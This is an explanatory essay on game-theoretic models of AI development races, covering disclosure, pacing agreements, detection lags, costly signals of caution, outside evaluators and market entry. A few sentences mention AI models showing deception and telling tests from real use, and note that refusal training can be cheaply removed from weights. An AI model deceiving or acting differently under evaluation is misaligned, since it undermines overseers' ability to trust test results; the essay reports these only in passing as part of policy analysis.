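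Less enmity has the opposite effect. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away half of the prize, and every team values the donated half as much as winning it, effective enmity falls by half and the leader can choose twice as much safety. They find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. Firms can therefore continue to support an agreement that makes the race safer even when disclosure makes it more dangerous.

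Any general claim about the effects of information may fail depending on how unequal the teams are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

A close race may not always be dangerous either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap always means less safety, but the teams choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. If enmity is high and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard cuts corners for a chance to win, and the risk falls if it catches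 up.

A leader that announces a breakthrough could make a distant or friendly rival give up, but could make a capable, hostile one gamble. To predict the response, the leader needs to know how its rivals feel about losing as well as how far behind they are.

Besides news about who is ahead, a developer can reveal that its system is more dangerous than anyone thought. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't learn this, because they already know exactly how safety affects the risk. In the simple games of the first section, such news could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided that rivals believed it and thought it applied to their own systems. The same system card can contain both a high score on a coding test, which shows rivals that they are behind, and evidence of deception, which gives them a reason to slow down.

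### Revealing the method

Publishing a method helps rivals catch up, but a leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they agree not to build weapons. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether rivals in AI could strike a similar bargain.

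In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Each discovery brings everyday benefits and has some chance of producing transformative AI, but research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both face a lower risk of accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, they go back to racing.

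The leader could not achieve the same thing with money. If it paid a lump sum, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

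The bargain can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one worked example, transformative AI is worth 1 per period to the winner and costs the loser 4:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it breaks the agreement because it has a good chance of winning a race.
- If it is two discoveries behind, both sides keep the agreement.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it expects to win anyway.

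This depends largely on the everyday benefits of AI. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are large, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader will share only with a rival that threatens to catch up. If they are larger still, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. Higher stakes in the race for transformative AI can help, because a leader with more to lose is willing to share with a rival that is further behind.

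Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. This would be staged disclosure with a condition attached. The condition is important because a leader that was two discoveries ahead and published one without getting anything in return would shrink the gap to one, and at that gap the laggard in the example would rather race.

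The bargain can work with imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager argue that a laggard could cheat a little without threatening the leader, and that large-scale cheating would involve hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. Measuring the gap between leader and laggard may be harder. The states in their model count discoveries, and whether the agreement holds depends on whether the count is one or two. Real developers have no such unit, and a laggard has good reason to think it is closer than the leader says.

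Gan goes further, concluding that if all developers published every capability finding at once, they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In Gan's three-developer race, publication keeps everyone at the same frontier, so research no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize.

Sharing findings also makes each developer take into account the full danger of its own research instead of a third of it. On a shared frontier, extra research by one developer brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and it raises the common hazard in the same proportion. Each developer then weighs time against danger as a common rule would. In Gan's calibration, developers would cut their research share to the common rule's 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if they stopped competing for the prize but kept their findings private.

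Gan points out that real releases fall short of this ideal in several ways:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. In Gan's contest, if a six-month delay in publishing led to arriving six months earlier, the odds against a rival would rise by a factor of about 1.57.
- **Private research.** Findings that a developer keeps to itself give it a reason to speed up again.
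- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach developers abroad, who may not publish anything in return. Gan's model leaves this effect out.

The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out what criminals or hostile states might do with published methods. Publication is not self-enforcing, because a developer that secretly withheld one important finding would regain the chance to pull ahead, which the shared frontier was supposed to remove.

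This makes Gan's result a poor argument for publishing a little more than developers do now. Full publication works because nobody can get ahead. Partial publication brings rivals closer together but still leaves them a reason to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader whose advantage is no greater than e has to give up half of its safety if it loses half of that advantage.

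Publishing only safety methods can still speed up the race, because developers may use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan calculates what happens if each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so it falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find that the response can even be strong enough to increase the risk, because a modest safety improvement may persuade a state to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the risk, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high.

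### Revealing a decision to slow

When two developers agree to go slowly, each needs to know that the other is still doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their pacing game. A new model stays inside the company for a time L before deployment, and it earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

Suppose both developers are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. The other keeps pacing for a lag of L, until the faster models appear. Then both race forever, but the cheat keeps the lead of (1 − g)L that it built in secret, where g is the speed of pacing. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because it increases this lead.

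With a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold, the value of cheating is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^−(r − α + βg + λ)s ds + e^β(1 − g)L ∫_L^∞ e^−(r − α + β + λ)s ds.

The first part covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. As before, α measures how strongly a developer's own progress raises its profits, β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the discount rate. Continuing to pace is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest lag at which pacing can survive, L\*, satisfies B(L\*) = P(0).

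Take the values from the earlier example: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. Pacing is again worth 0.4, and the equation for L\* simplifies to

e^−(1.5 + λ)L\* = 2(2 + λ)(1 − 0.4(1.5 + λ)).

Fudenberg and Koh do not give numerical values for L\*, but solving this equation for several hazards produces the following.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Cheat's profits compared with a level race |
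|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% higher |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% higher |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% higher |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% higher |

The model's time units don't correspond to months or years, so the last column is easier to interpret. It compares the cheat's profits after detection with what it would have earned at the same moment if both developers had raced from the start. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing breaks down if secrecy would give a cheat a lasting advantage of more than 10%. At 0.9, the developers have more to fear from a race, so pacing can hold for advantages up to 36%.

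The basic model's cutoffs still apply. Pacing fails at any lag, however short, when the hazard is below 0.5, and it can survive any lag when the hazard is 1 or higher. Disclosure therefore matters most when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Even then, it only makes pacing possible, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

Shortening the lag requires giving rivals continuing information about models that the developer has not yet deployed, which a press release about slowing down does not do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows research inside the company, could provide this information. Their example is METR, which tests AI models. If rivals also accept such an evaluator, a developer can benefit from accepting one because each side then has less reason to suspect the other.

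The model probably understates the case for looking inside companies. It assumes that an AI system creates no danger until deployment, but a powerful system could cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. The model also assumes that the lag is fixed and that both developers know how long it is. If rivals can only guess how far a developer's internal systems have advanced, they may wrongly suspect it of cheating.

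### When a rival may never stop

Quick detection is less useful if the rival wouldn't respond to what it sees. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) examines this problem in a game where stopping is permanent. Each of two developers advances at a constant speed until it stops. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so once both have stopped, they are safe and can keep earning profits from what they have built.

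First suppose that each developer sees immediately when the other stops. The stopping threshold is the first point at which the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which further progress would raise a developer's own profits if its rival stood still. In every equilibrium, the frontier stops at or before this threshold. A developer left racing alone at the threshold would rather stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and be sure that the developer will follow.

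For example, suppose progress raises a developer's own profits at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a continuous rate of 40% per unit of time. With perfect visibility, both developers stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after ln(0.5/0.1)/0.4, or about 4.0 units of time. If each one's progress also lowers the other's profits at a rate of 0.25, competition makes them stop too late. They would do better to stop together after about 2.3 units, when the hazard reaches 0.25.

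News that travels slowly may not end the race. When one developer stops first, its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. Suppose the hazard is constant at 1, the two profit rates are still 0.5 and 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If the average detection lag is more than 15 units of time, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each developer thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Otherwise, the rival is responsive, meaning that it stops when stopping serves it best. The outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks it is that the other is responsive. With the same numbers and an average detection lag of 3.3 units, there are three zones:

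- **Low trust, below about 7%.** In every equilibrium, neither developer ever stops.
- **Medium trust, from about 7% to 26%.** Responsive developers may all stop at once, or they may all race forever. Each is willing to stop on an agreed date, but neither is willing to go first.
- **High trust, above about 26%.** Stopping first can be worthwhile even without an agreement. Two responsive developers may still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust increases.

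These percentages are low because disaster is so likely in the example. A developer that stops safely alongside its rival gets 10 times its current profit flow, while one that races forever gets only 1.18 times, so even a small chance that the rival will stop is worth a lot. With a milder hazard, developers would need more confidence that their rivals will stop.

Faster detection helps a developer that stops first, because a responsive rival will join it sooner. But if both have agreed to stop on the same date, faster detection makes it tempting for each to keep going briefly and see whether the other stops. If proof will arrive quickly, a developer loses little by waiting and avoids stopping alone.

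In this example, two developers each think there is an 8% chance that the other is responsive (odds of 0.09). The table shows the value of each course of action as a multiple of current profit flow.

| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
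| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

When the lag is 3.3, stopping on the agreed date beats waiting for proof, so an agreement to stop immediately can hold. When the lag is 1.0, waiting is better, so each developer would wait for the other to stop and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even though the developers have better information than they do at a lag of 3.3. When the lag is 0.4, stopping first beats racing forever, and one developer can stop first while the other follows.

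For this level of trust, early stopping disappears when the average lag falls below about 2.3 units and becomes possible again, though not guaranteed, below about 0.56. At a lag of 0.4, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an upper bound of 75% on the probability that two responsive developers will race forever. Even instant detection would lower that bound only to 30%, because each developer may still hold out in the hope that the other will stop first.

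A developer thinking of stopping alone should therefore make its decision as visible as possible. But if two developers plan to stop together and don't trust each other much, slightly better monitoring could wreck their agreement. They could avoid this by improving monitoring enough to make going first worthwhile, or by building more trust beforehand.

Disclosures about danger can also change the race. The stopping threshold assumes that danger ends when progress ends. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a developer then stops only when the rate at which progress raises its profits is no more than the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is growing by 0.1 per unit of time, and progress would raise profits at a rate of 0.3. If the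 hazard is now 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and the developer stops. If the hazard is already 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 and the developer continues, because it has little future left to protect. A warning that existing systems are already very dangerous could therefore encourage racing, whereas a warning that the next step would greatly increase the danger would discourage it.

The temptation to wait for proof also depends on whether stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that has stopped can't restart to punish a rival that broke the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows restarting, and in that case a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. Real pauses are closer to the second case because a company that stops training can usually start again. Two developers that want to stop on the same day should therefore agree in advance that either may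 resume if the other doesn't stop. Fast detection would then strengthen their agreement.

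## How rivals can tell real caution from talk

Two developers that would each stop if the other did may still race, because neither can tell whether the other is sincere. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei agreed. Both may have meant it, but asking developers what they would do doesn't help much, because one that planned to keep racing could have said the same.

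A developer that plans to race also has a reason to say it will be cautious. In the assurance game from the first section, a player that races gets 2 if its rival is cautious and 1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to expect caution and respond with caution. Economists call such statements cheap talk because making them doesn't lower the speaker's payoff, so an insincere speaker can make them as easily as a sincere one.

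In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why people listen to someone they know is trying to change their minds. One answer is that the two sides share an interest. Rival developers share an interest in avoiding disaster, but the assurance game shows that this may not make their promises believable. Another answer is that some messages are easier to send if they are true.

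### When a delay proves something

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signaling with education as his main example, according to his Nobel Prize profile, *A. Michael Spence*. If a degree is easier for able students to earn than for others, employers can infer ability from it, even if the course taught nothing useful.

A delay could work in the same way. Suppose a developer is either sincere and will stay cautious if its rivals do, or an opportunist that wants its rivals to slow down so that it can pull ahead. Its rivals don't know which. Either type could publicly delay a finished model by six months. The delay lowers a sincere developer's payoff by 2, because it would have spent much of the time on safety tests anyway. It lowers an opportunist's payoff by 6, because an opportunist cares more about losing sales and ground to rivals. Being believed sincere raises either type's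 payoff by 4.

If credibility is worth 4 to a developer, and delay sets a sincere developer back by 2 and an opportunist by 6, the sincere developer gains 2 overall by delaying and the opportunist loses 2. Only the sincere developer delays, so rivals can conclude that any developer that delays is sincere. In general, a signal separates the two types if the benefit of credibility is at least the sincere sender's loss from signaling and less than the insincere sender's. In this example, the benefit must be at least 2 and less than 6.

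If credibility is worth less than 2, even a sincere developer won't delay. This could easily happen if rivals would believe the signal but hardly respond to it. In Gan's three-developer race, the rivals of a restrained developer are certain it will hold back, yet they finish only about two months later than they otherwise would.

Now suppose the delay brings the opportunist publicity worth 3, because journalists write about a model said to be too powerful to release. Its net loss from delaying falls from 6 to 3, which is less than the 4 it gains from credibility, so it delays too. Rivals can then no longer use the delay to tell the two types apart. If they gave the developer a 30% chance of being sincere before the delay, they should give it the same chance afterwards. Critics who call restricted releases marketing make much the same objection. They could be right that the delay isn't evidence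 of sincerity even if the developer is sincere.

A longer delay might restore the signal. Suppose a sincere developer loses a third of a unit for each month of delay and an opportunist loses a whole unit. Without the publicity, the delay has to last at least four months to deter the opportunist. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses the same rule, in which the smallest signal that separates the two types makes an imitator lose exactly what it would gain by imitating. With the publicity, an opportunist would gain more by imitating, so the delay has to last at least seven months, and the sincere developer's loss rises from 1.3 to 2.3 units.

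The example assumes that a delay hurts opportunists more than sincere developers. But a sincere start-up that is running out of money might not survive a six-month delay that a rich opportunist would barely notice. In that case, rivals who see a developer delay learn that it is rich, but not whether it is cautious.

### Four ways to pay

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts Thomas Schelling's argument, made in the 1950s, that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs. A leader who ties hands will suffer later for breaking a commitment, usually because voters punish it, whereas a leader who sinks costs uses up resources at once, for example by mobilizing troops.

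In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek sorted costly signals into four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The first three examples below are theirs, and the last comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

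| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems and on the chips in data centers |
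| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its word |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also count Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an installment cost, though rivals could not have seen it at the time. Their example of a reducible cost is investment in interpretable models.

Real signals rarely fit a single category. A testing facility is a sunk cost, but it can also help a reckless developer improve its products, which lowers the signal's net cost. Quek makes a similar point about mobilizing troops, which costs money now but also raises the chance of winning a war and can embarrass a leader who then backs down.

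A signal can be much less of a burden for honest senders if what they lose depends on their later behavior. Suppose a developer puts 5 in escrow for a year and will lose it if it trains a larger model in that time. An opportunist that intends to train one anyway would gain 4 from credibility but forfeit 5, so it doesn't make the deposit. A sincere developer gets the 5 back and loses only the interest, which is 0.25 at 5%. A delay long enough to deter the same opportunist would reduce the sincere developer's payoff by at least 1.3. But escrow needs a neutral party who can tell whether the developer has broken its promise.

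Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while even small reducible costs made it more credible. Quek was studying international politics, and executives may react differently. If they react similarly, a short delay or a modest safety budget may be no more convincing to rivals than a press release.

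### When the prize outweighs the signal

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack it first. This kind of restraint concerns how a country uses AI, so a country could show it while developing AI as fast as possible.

One of two difficulties is the "power shift" problem. Rivals have to judge from a signal how the sender will behave once it is far more powerful, when the gains from aggression may greatly exceed any cost it bore earlier. An aggressive state would willingly bear the same sunk or installment costs as a peaceful one, wait until nobody could stop it, and then attack. It even has more to gain than a peaceful state from reassuring its rivals, because their patience gives it a chance of dominance.

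In the delay example, this can make separation impossible. Suppose credibility also gives the opportunist a 10% chance of an unassailable lead, which it values at 100. Credibility is then worth 14 to the opportunist instead of 4, so only a delay of at least 14 months would deter it. A sincere developer would lose about 4.7 from that delay and gain only 4, so any delay long enough to deter the opportunist would deter the sincere developer too. Because the opportunist loses three times as much from each month of delay, a delay can separate the two only if credibility is worth no more than three times as much to the opportunist as to the sincere developer.

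Tying hands also has a weakness, because a broken promise may go unpunished. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other states normally punish a state that cheats in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, provided that the sum at stake is large enough to outweigh the gains from aggression.

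The "type shift" problem is that the sender's aims may change. New leaders may take over, or the current ones may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose a signal proves beyond doubt that a developer is sincere today, but its rivals think there is a 20% chance each year that it will permanently stop being sincere. After three years, they should be only 51% confident that it is still sincere. Evidence that keeps arriving is therefore more useful than a single large sacrifice. This is also why Patell and Guest value regular diplomacy, even though they call private assurances cheap talk.

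Both difficulties also apply to companies. A new chief executive or owner can change a company's aims, and a company that expects AI to automate its own research may think the winner will keep its lead permanently. But if a lead lasts only a few months, the prize is much smaller than world domination, and a company could put enough money at stake to match it. Companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, whereas no court could enforce a dominant superpower's promises.

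Foreign rivals may not distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently treated the company's capabilities as part of American state power. An American developer that wants to reassure a Chinese one may therefore need its government's support. CSET also notes that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make commitments more credible. In September 2026, American developers who wanted a slower pace did not have that support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

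Patell and Guest are more optimistic about reassurance when rivals are unsure whether AI can give one country a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain it first, and whether it would abuse its position. Reassurance then only has to keep rivals below the point at which they would attack, and several imperfect measures together might do that.

Partial reassurance could be enough in an AI race too. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, nobody stops if trust is below about 7%, while stopping first can be worthwhile if trust is above about 26%. Suppose a rival thinks there is only a 5% chance that a developer is responsive. The developer then sends a signal that every responsive developer would send, but only one in eight unresponsive developers would. The rival's trust should rise to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125), or about 30%. If half of the unresponsive developers would send the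 signal, trust rises only to about 10%, where both stopping and racing are possible.

The most credible signal of caution may be a bad one to send, because it could leave a developer unable to respond if a rival races. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible for the sender to misuse its power. A developer could do something similar by selling the chips it needs to race. Rivals would believe it, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, they would then have nothing to lose by racing. An escrow agreement could leave the developer free to respond if only the side that races first loses its deposit.

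### Warnings from a competitor

A developer can also try to slow its rivals by warning them of a danger it has discovered. Rivals have reason to be suspicious, because the developer gains if they stop. Axios notes that AI companies have been issuing warnings for years while their business has grown enormously.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two developers who each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Even evidence of imminent danger won't lead to joint action if the rival suspects that the evidence exaggerates the risk.

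Some invented numbers show how much suspicion can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is about to emerge. The warning system goes off 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning from an honest developer should therefore raise a rival's estimate from 10% to 50%. But if the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would issue a warning whatever its system detected, the estimate should rise only to 16%. A rival that needs an estimate of at least 30% to start a safety project would then do nothing, even if the warning was honest.

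One of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", named for a system's tendency to stay in its current state after conditions change. Developers are so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger coordinated safety work.

A developer can also damage trust by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe. Suppose each safety test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. A developer that runs ten independent tests has a 65% chance of at least one alarm even if there is no danger. If it publishes only the alarming results, a rival who doesn't know how many tests it ran can learn very little from them. Publishing the reassuring results as well would make the warning less dramatic but easier to believe.

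A warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, probably in part because such a rival would soon expose a false warning. A developer that is far ahead will probably discover new dangers first, but its rivals will have no comparable system on which to check its claims. By the time they have one, much of the opportunity to prevent the danger may have passed. The leader could help them check sooner by sharing its tests or giving them limited access to its model, but this would also reveal more about its capabilities.

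### What makes a signal hard to fake

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) concludes that nobody can directly distinguish a company that means its ethical commitments from one that makes them to please customers and regulators. Rivals should instead look for signals that are hard to send unless they are true.

Rosenstock borrows two examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't do it. Poisonous frogs have bright colors that warn predators off, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colors. A signal that is easy to fake can still be made reliable by attaching a burden to it, as long as honest senders can bear it.

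Rosenstock's framework suggests six questions to ask about a developer's signal:

- Could the developer send it without doing what it implies?
- Can an honest developer afford it and remain competitive?
- Does it mean the same thing to rivals, customers and regulators?
- Will other developers adopt it?
- Can outsiders see the good behavior behind it?
- Once people reward the signal, will developers learn to produce it without the behavior?

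Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 does well on some of these tests and badly on others. The company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release publicly, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Its length proves little, because a developer can now have AI write much of such a document. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, this kind of assistance can make imitation so easy that strong and weak senders produce the same signal. The sales Anthropic gave up are harder to fake, though publicity may have made up for some of them. A regulator could also take the announcement as a sign that the model is dangerous, while a rival could take it as a sign that Anthropic is ahead of everyone.

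A developer can mislead without lying. Rosenstock notes that companies can highlight a good score on one measure and leave out bad scores on related ones. Readers tend to assume they are getting everything relevant. Companies can also pass their claims through academic or government channels, which makes them look more neutral than they are.

Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor earlier modeled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players who had betrayed a partner could apologize. Cooperation could evolve if apologies required a sacrifice or were hard to fake, even though some players apologized insincerely. The same players also had to interact often enough, and some had to be willing to accept an apology at the risk of another betrayal. The few companies at the AI frontier interact repeatedly, which is encouraging. But a company that expects to win permanently has little reason to protect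 its reputation just before it wins. Rosenstock doesn't test the framework on data from AI companies, so it is more useful for finding weaknesses in a signal than for predicting how rivals will respond.

### What outside evaluators can check

Outside evaluators can make some signals harder to fake. With access to a model, they can confirm its test scores and show that it has dangerous capabilities. It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability, because evaluators may have failed to find it, and models can now distinguish tests from real use. An evaluator embedded in the company can check more, including its plans and its use of computing power. Such an evaluator could have checked whether Anthropic really planned to begin pretraining in November.

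Patell and Guest explain that to be sure a country has no dangerous AI, rivals would have to verify that its known systems are safe and that it has no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Evaluators face the same problem on a smaller scale with a company, because they may watch every project in its own data centers and still miss one that runs on rented chips elsewhere.

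A check can also go out of date. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Evaluators therefore have to confirm that the model in use is still the one they tested.

Developers worry that inspections will reveal their methods. CSET describes a tension between openness and security, and recommends considering how and through which channels to reveal information, as well as whether to reveal it. For example, an evaluator could tell rivals that a training run has stopped without revealing how the model works. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator, and they may not if the developer chose and pays it.

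Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reads *Racing to Ruin* as an argument for "trust, but verify", and compares the tools AI companies would need with those of nuclear arms control. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in whether rivals believe its promises. Evaluators are most useful for checking promises about specific actions. They can check whether a company kept its promise not to start a training run before January, but not whether it would have kept that promise if it had been about to win.

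## Entering a race late, small or in public

A developer makes its first choice about caution when it decides whether to join the race and on what scale, before it has a model to test. Economists who study market entry have found that a newcomer can gain by being visibly small.

### Staying small enough to tolerate

Gelman and Salop (1983), in *Judo Economics*, consider an entrant that is less efficient than the established firm. The prospect of a price war would keep the entrant out if it could serve the whole market. But if it limits its capacity enough, and the incumbent believes it will keep to that limit, the incumbent does better by accepting the entrant than by starting a price war.

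Suppose an incumbent has no production costs and 100 customers who each pay 10. An entrant spends 2 on each unit and sells it for 6. The incumbent can keep its price and lose the customers the entrant serves, or match the entrant's price and keep everyone.

| Customers the entrant can serve | Incumbent's revenue if it makes room | Incumbent's revenue if it matches the price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 600 |
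| 40 | 600 | 600 |
| 60 | 400 | 600 |

The incumbent tolerates an entrant that can serve up to 40 customers, and that entrant earns up to 160, but an entrant that can serve 60 provokes a fight and earns nothing. A low price also helps the entrant, because it makes matching it more expensive for the incumbent. At a price of 5, the incumbent would tolerate losing 50 customers. In Gelman and Salop's 1982 working paper, *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, the entrant both commits to staying small and sets a low price.

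A cautious developer hopes for more than tolerance. The incumbent in the example carries on as before, so a small entrant avoids intensifying the competition but gives nobody a reason to slow down. The incumbent also tolerates the entrant because it is unimportant, which is a problem for a developer that wants to remain important.

In *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) give a more general account of such commitments. The best strategy depends on whether a firm's investment hurts or helps its rival and on how the rival responds to aggression.

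| | The rival backs off when attacked | The rival hits back |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment hurts the rival** | Top dog: invest heavily | Puppy dog: invest little |
| **Investment helps the rival** | Lean and hungry look: invest little | Fat cat: invest heavily |

*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, gives the example of a newcomer to one of Sony's markets. The newcomer could enter on a large scale so that Sony stays out, which makes it a top dog, or enter with a small capacity so that Sony does not feel threatened. The page calls the second strategy a fat cat, but the usual name is puppy dog. Judo economics is a puppy-dog strategy. It suits an entrant whose rival answers aggression with aggression and restraint with restraint, as in the assurance game. If the rival would take advantage of restraint, as in chicken, the top dog does better.

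### The prospect of a rival

An entrant can change a race before joining it. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. A firm without a rival would wait until further savings were no longer worth the delay. When there are two firms, each wants to adopt just before the other. This brings the first adoption forward until going first is worth no more than going second.

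Qi (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to AI models. In the main numerical example, a model's quality rises from 0 towards 1, with diminishing returns, and the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. A developer with no rival would release after 2.4 units of time, at a quality of 0.91. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 units, at a quality of 0.32. The leader then has a large share of the market with a poor model, while the follower can take its time and release a good model to a small share. Both positions are worth about 0.21.

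On these numbers, a promise to be late could be very effective. Suppose the entrant binds itself not to release before time 2.4. The incumbent can then safely wait almost that long, which raises its payoff from 0.21 to 0.50. The entrant comes second but still gets 0.21, the same as it would have got by racing. The first model to reach the public is nearly three times as good as it would have been in a race.

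But the promise has to be binding, because the entrant could get 0.50 by jumping ahead just before 2.4, and an incumbent that foresees this will release early. An entrant that merely says it is in no hurry may therefore hasten the first release.

Qi claims that both developers release at 0.38, and cites as confirmation the four frontier models that appeared within days of each other in November 2025. But under the paper's own payoffs, two developers that released together at 0.38 would get about 0.15 each, and either could get 0.21 by holding back instead. The clustering of releases therefore needs another explanation.

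### Why staying small is hard to promise in AI

An AI developer can rent more chips and serve the same model to many more people, whereas an airline with three aircraft can't suddenly carry as many passengers as an airline with thirty. In the earlier example of a 20-customer entrant, an incumbent that expected the entrant to grow to 60 customers would therefore have good reason to fight it now.

A developer also has strong reasons to grow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several advantages of being early and large. Users generate data that improve the model, better models help program their successors, and customers who have built their work around one system are reluctant to switch. The cost of frontier models is also rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, and a company that stays small may soon have no frontier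 model.

Anthropic's early history shows how quickly a small entrant's plans can grow. The company raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion on a single model over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, so an incumbent that read it would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to stay small.

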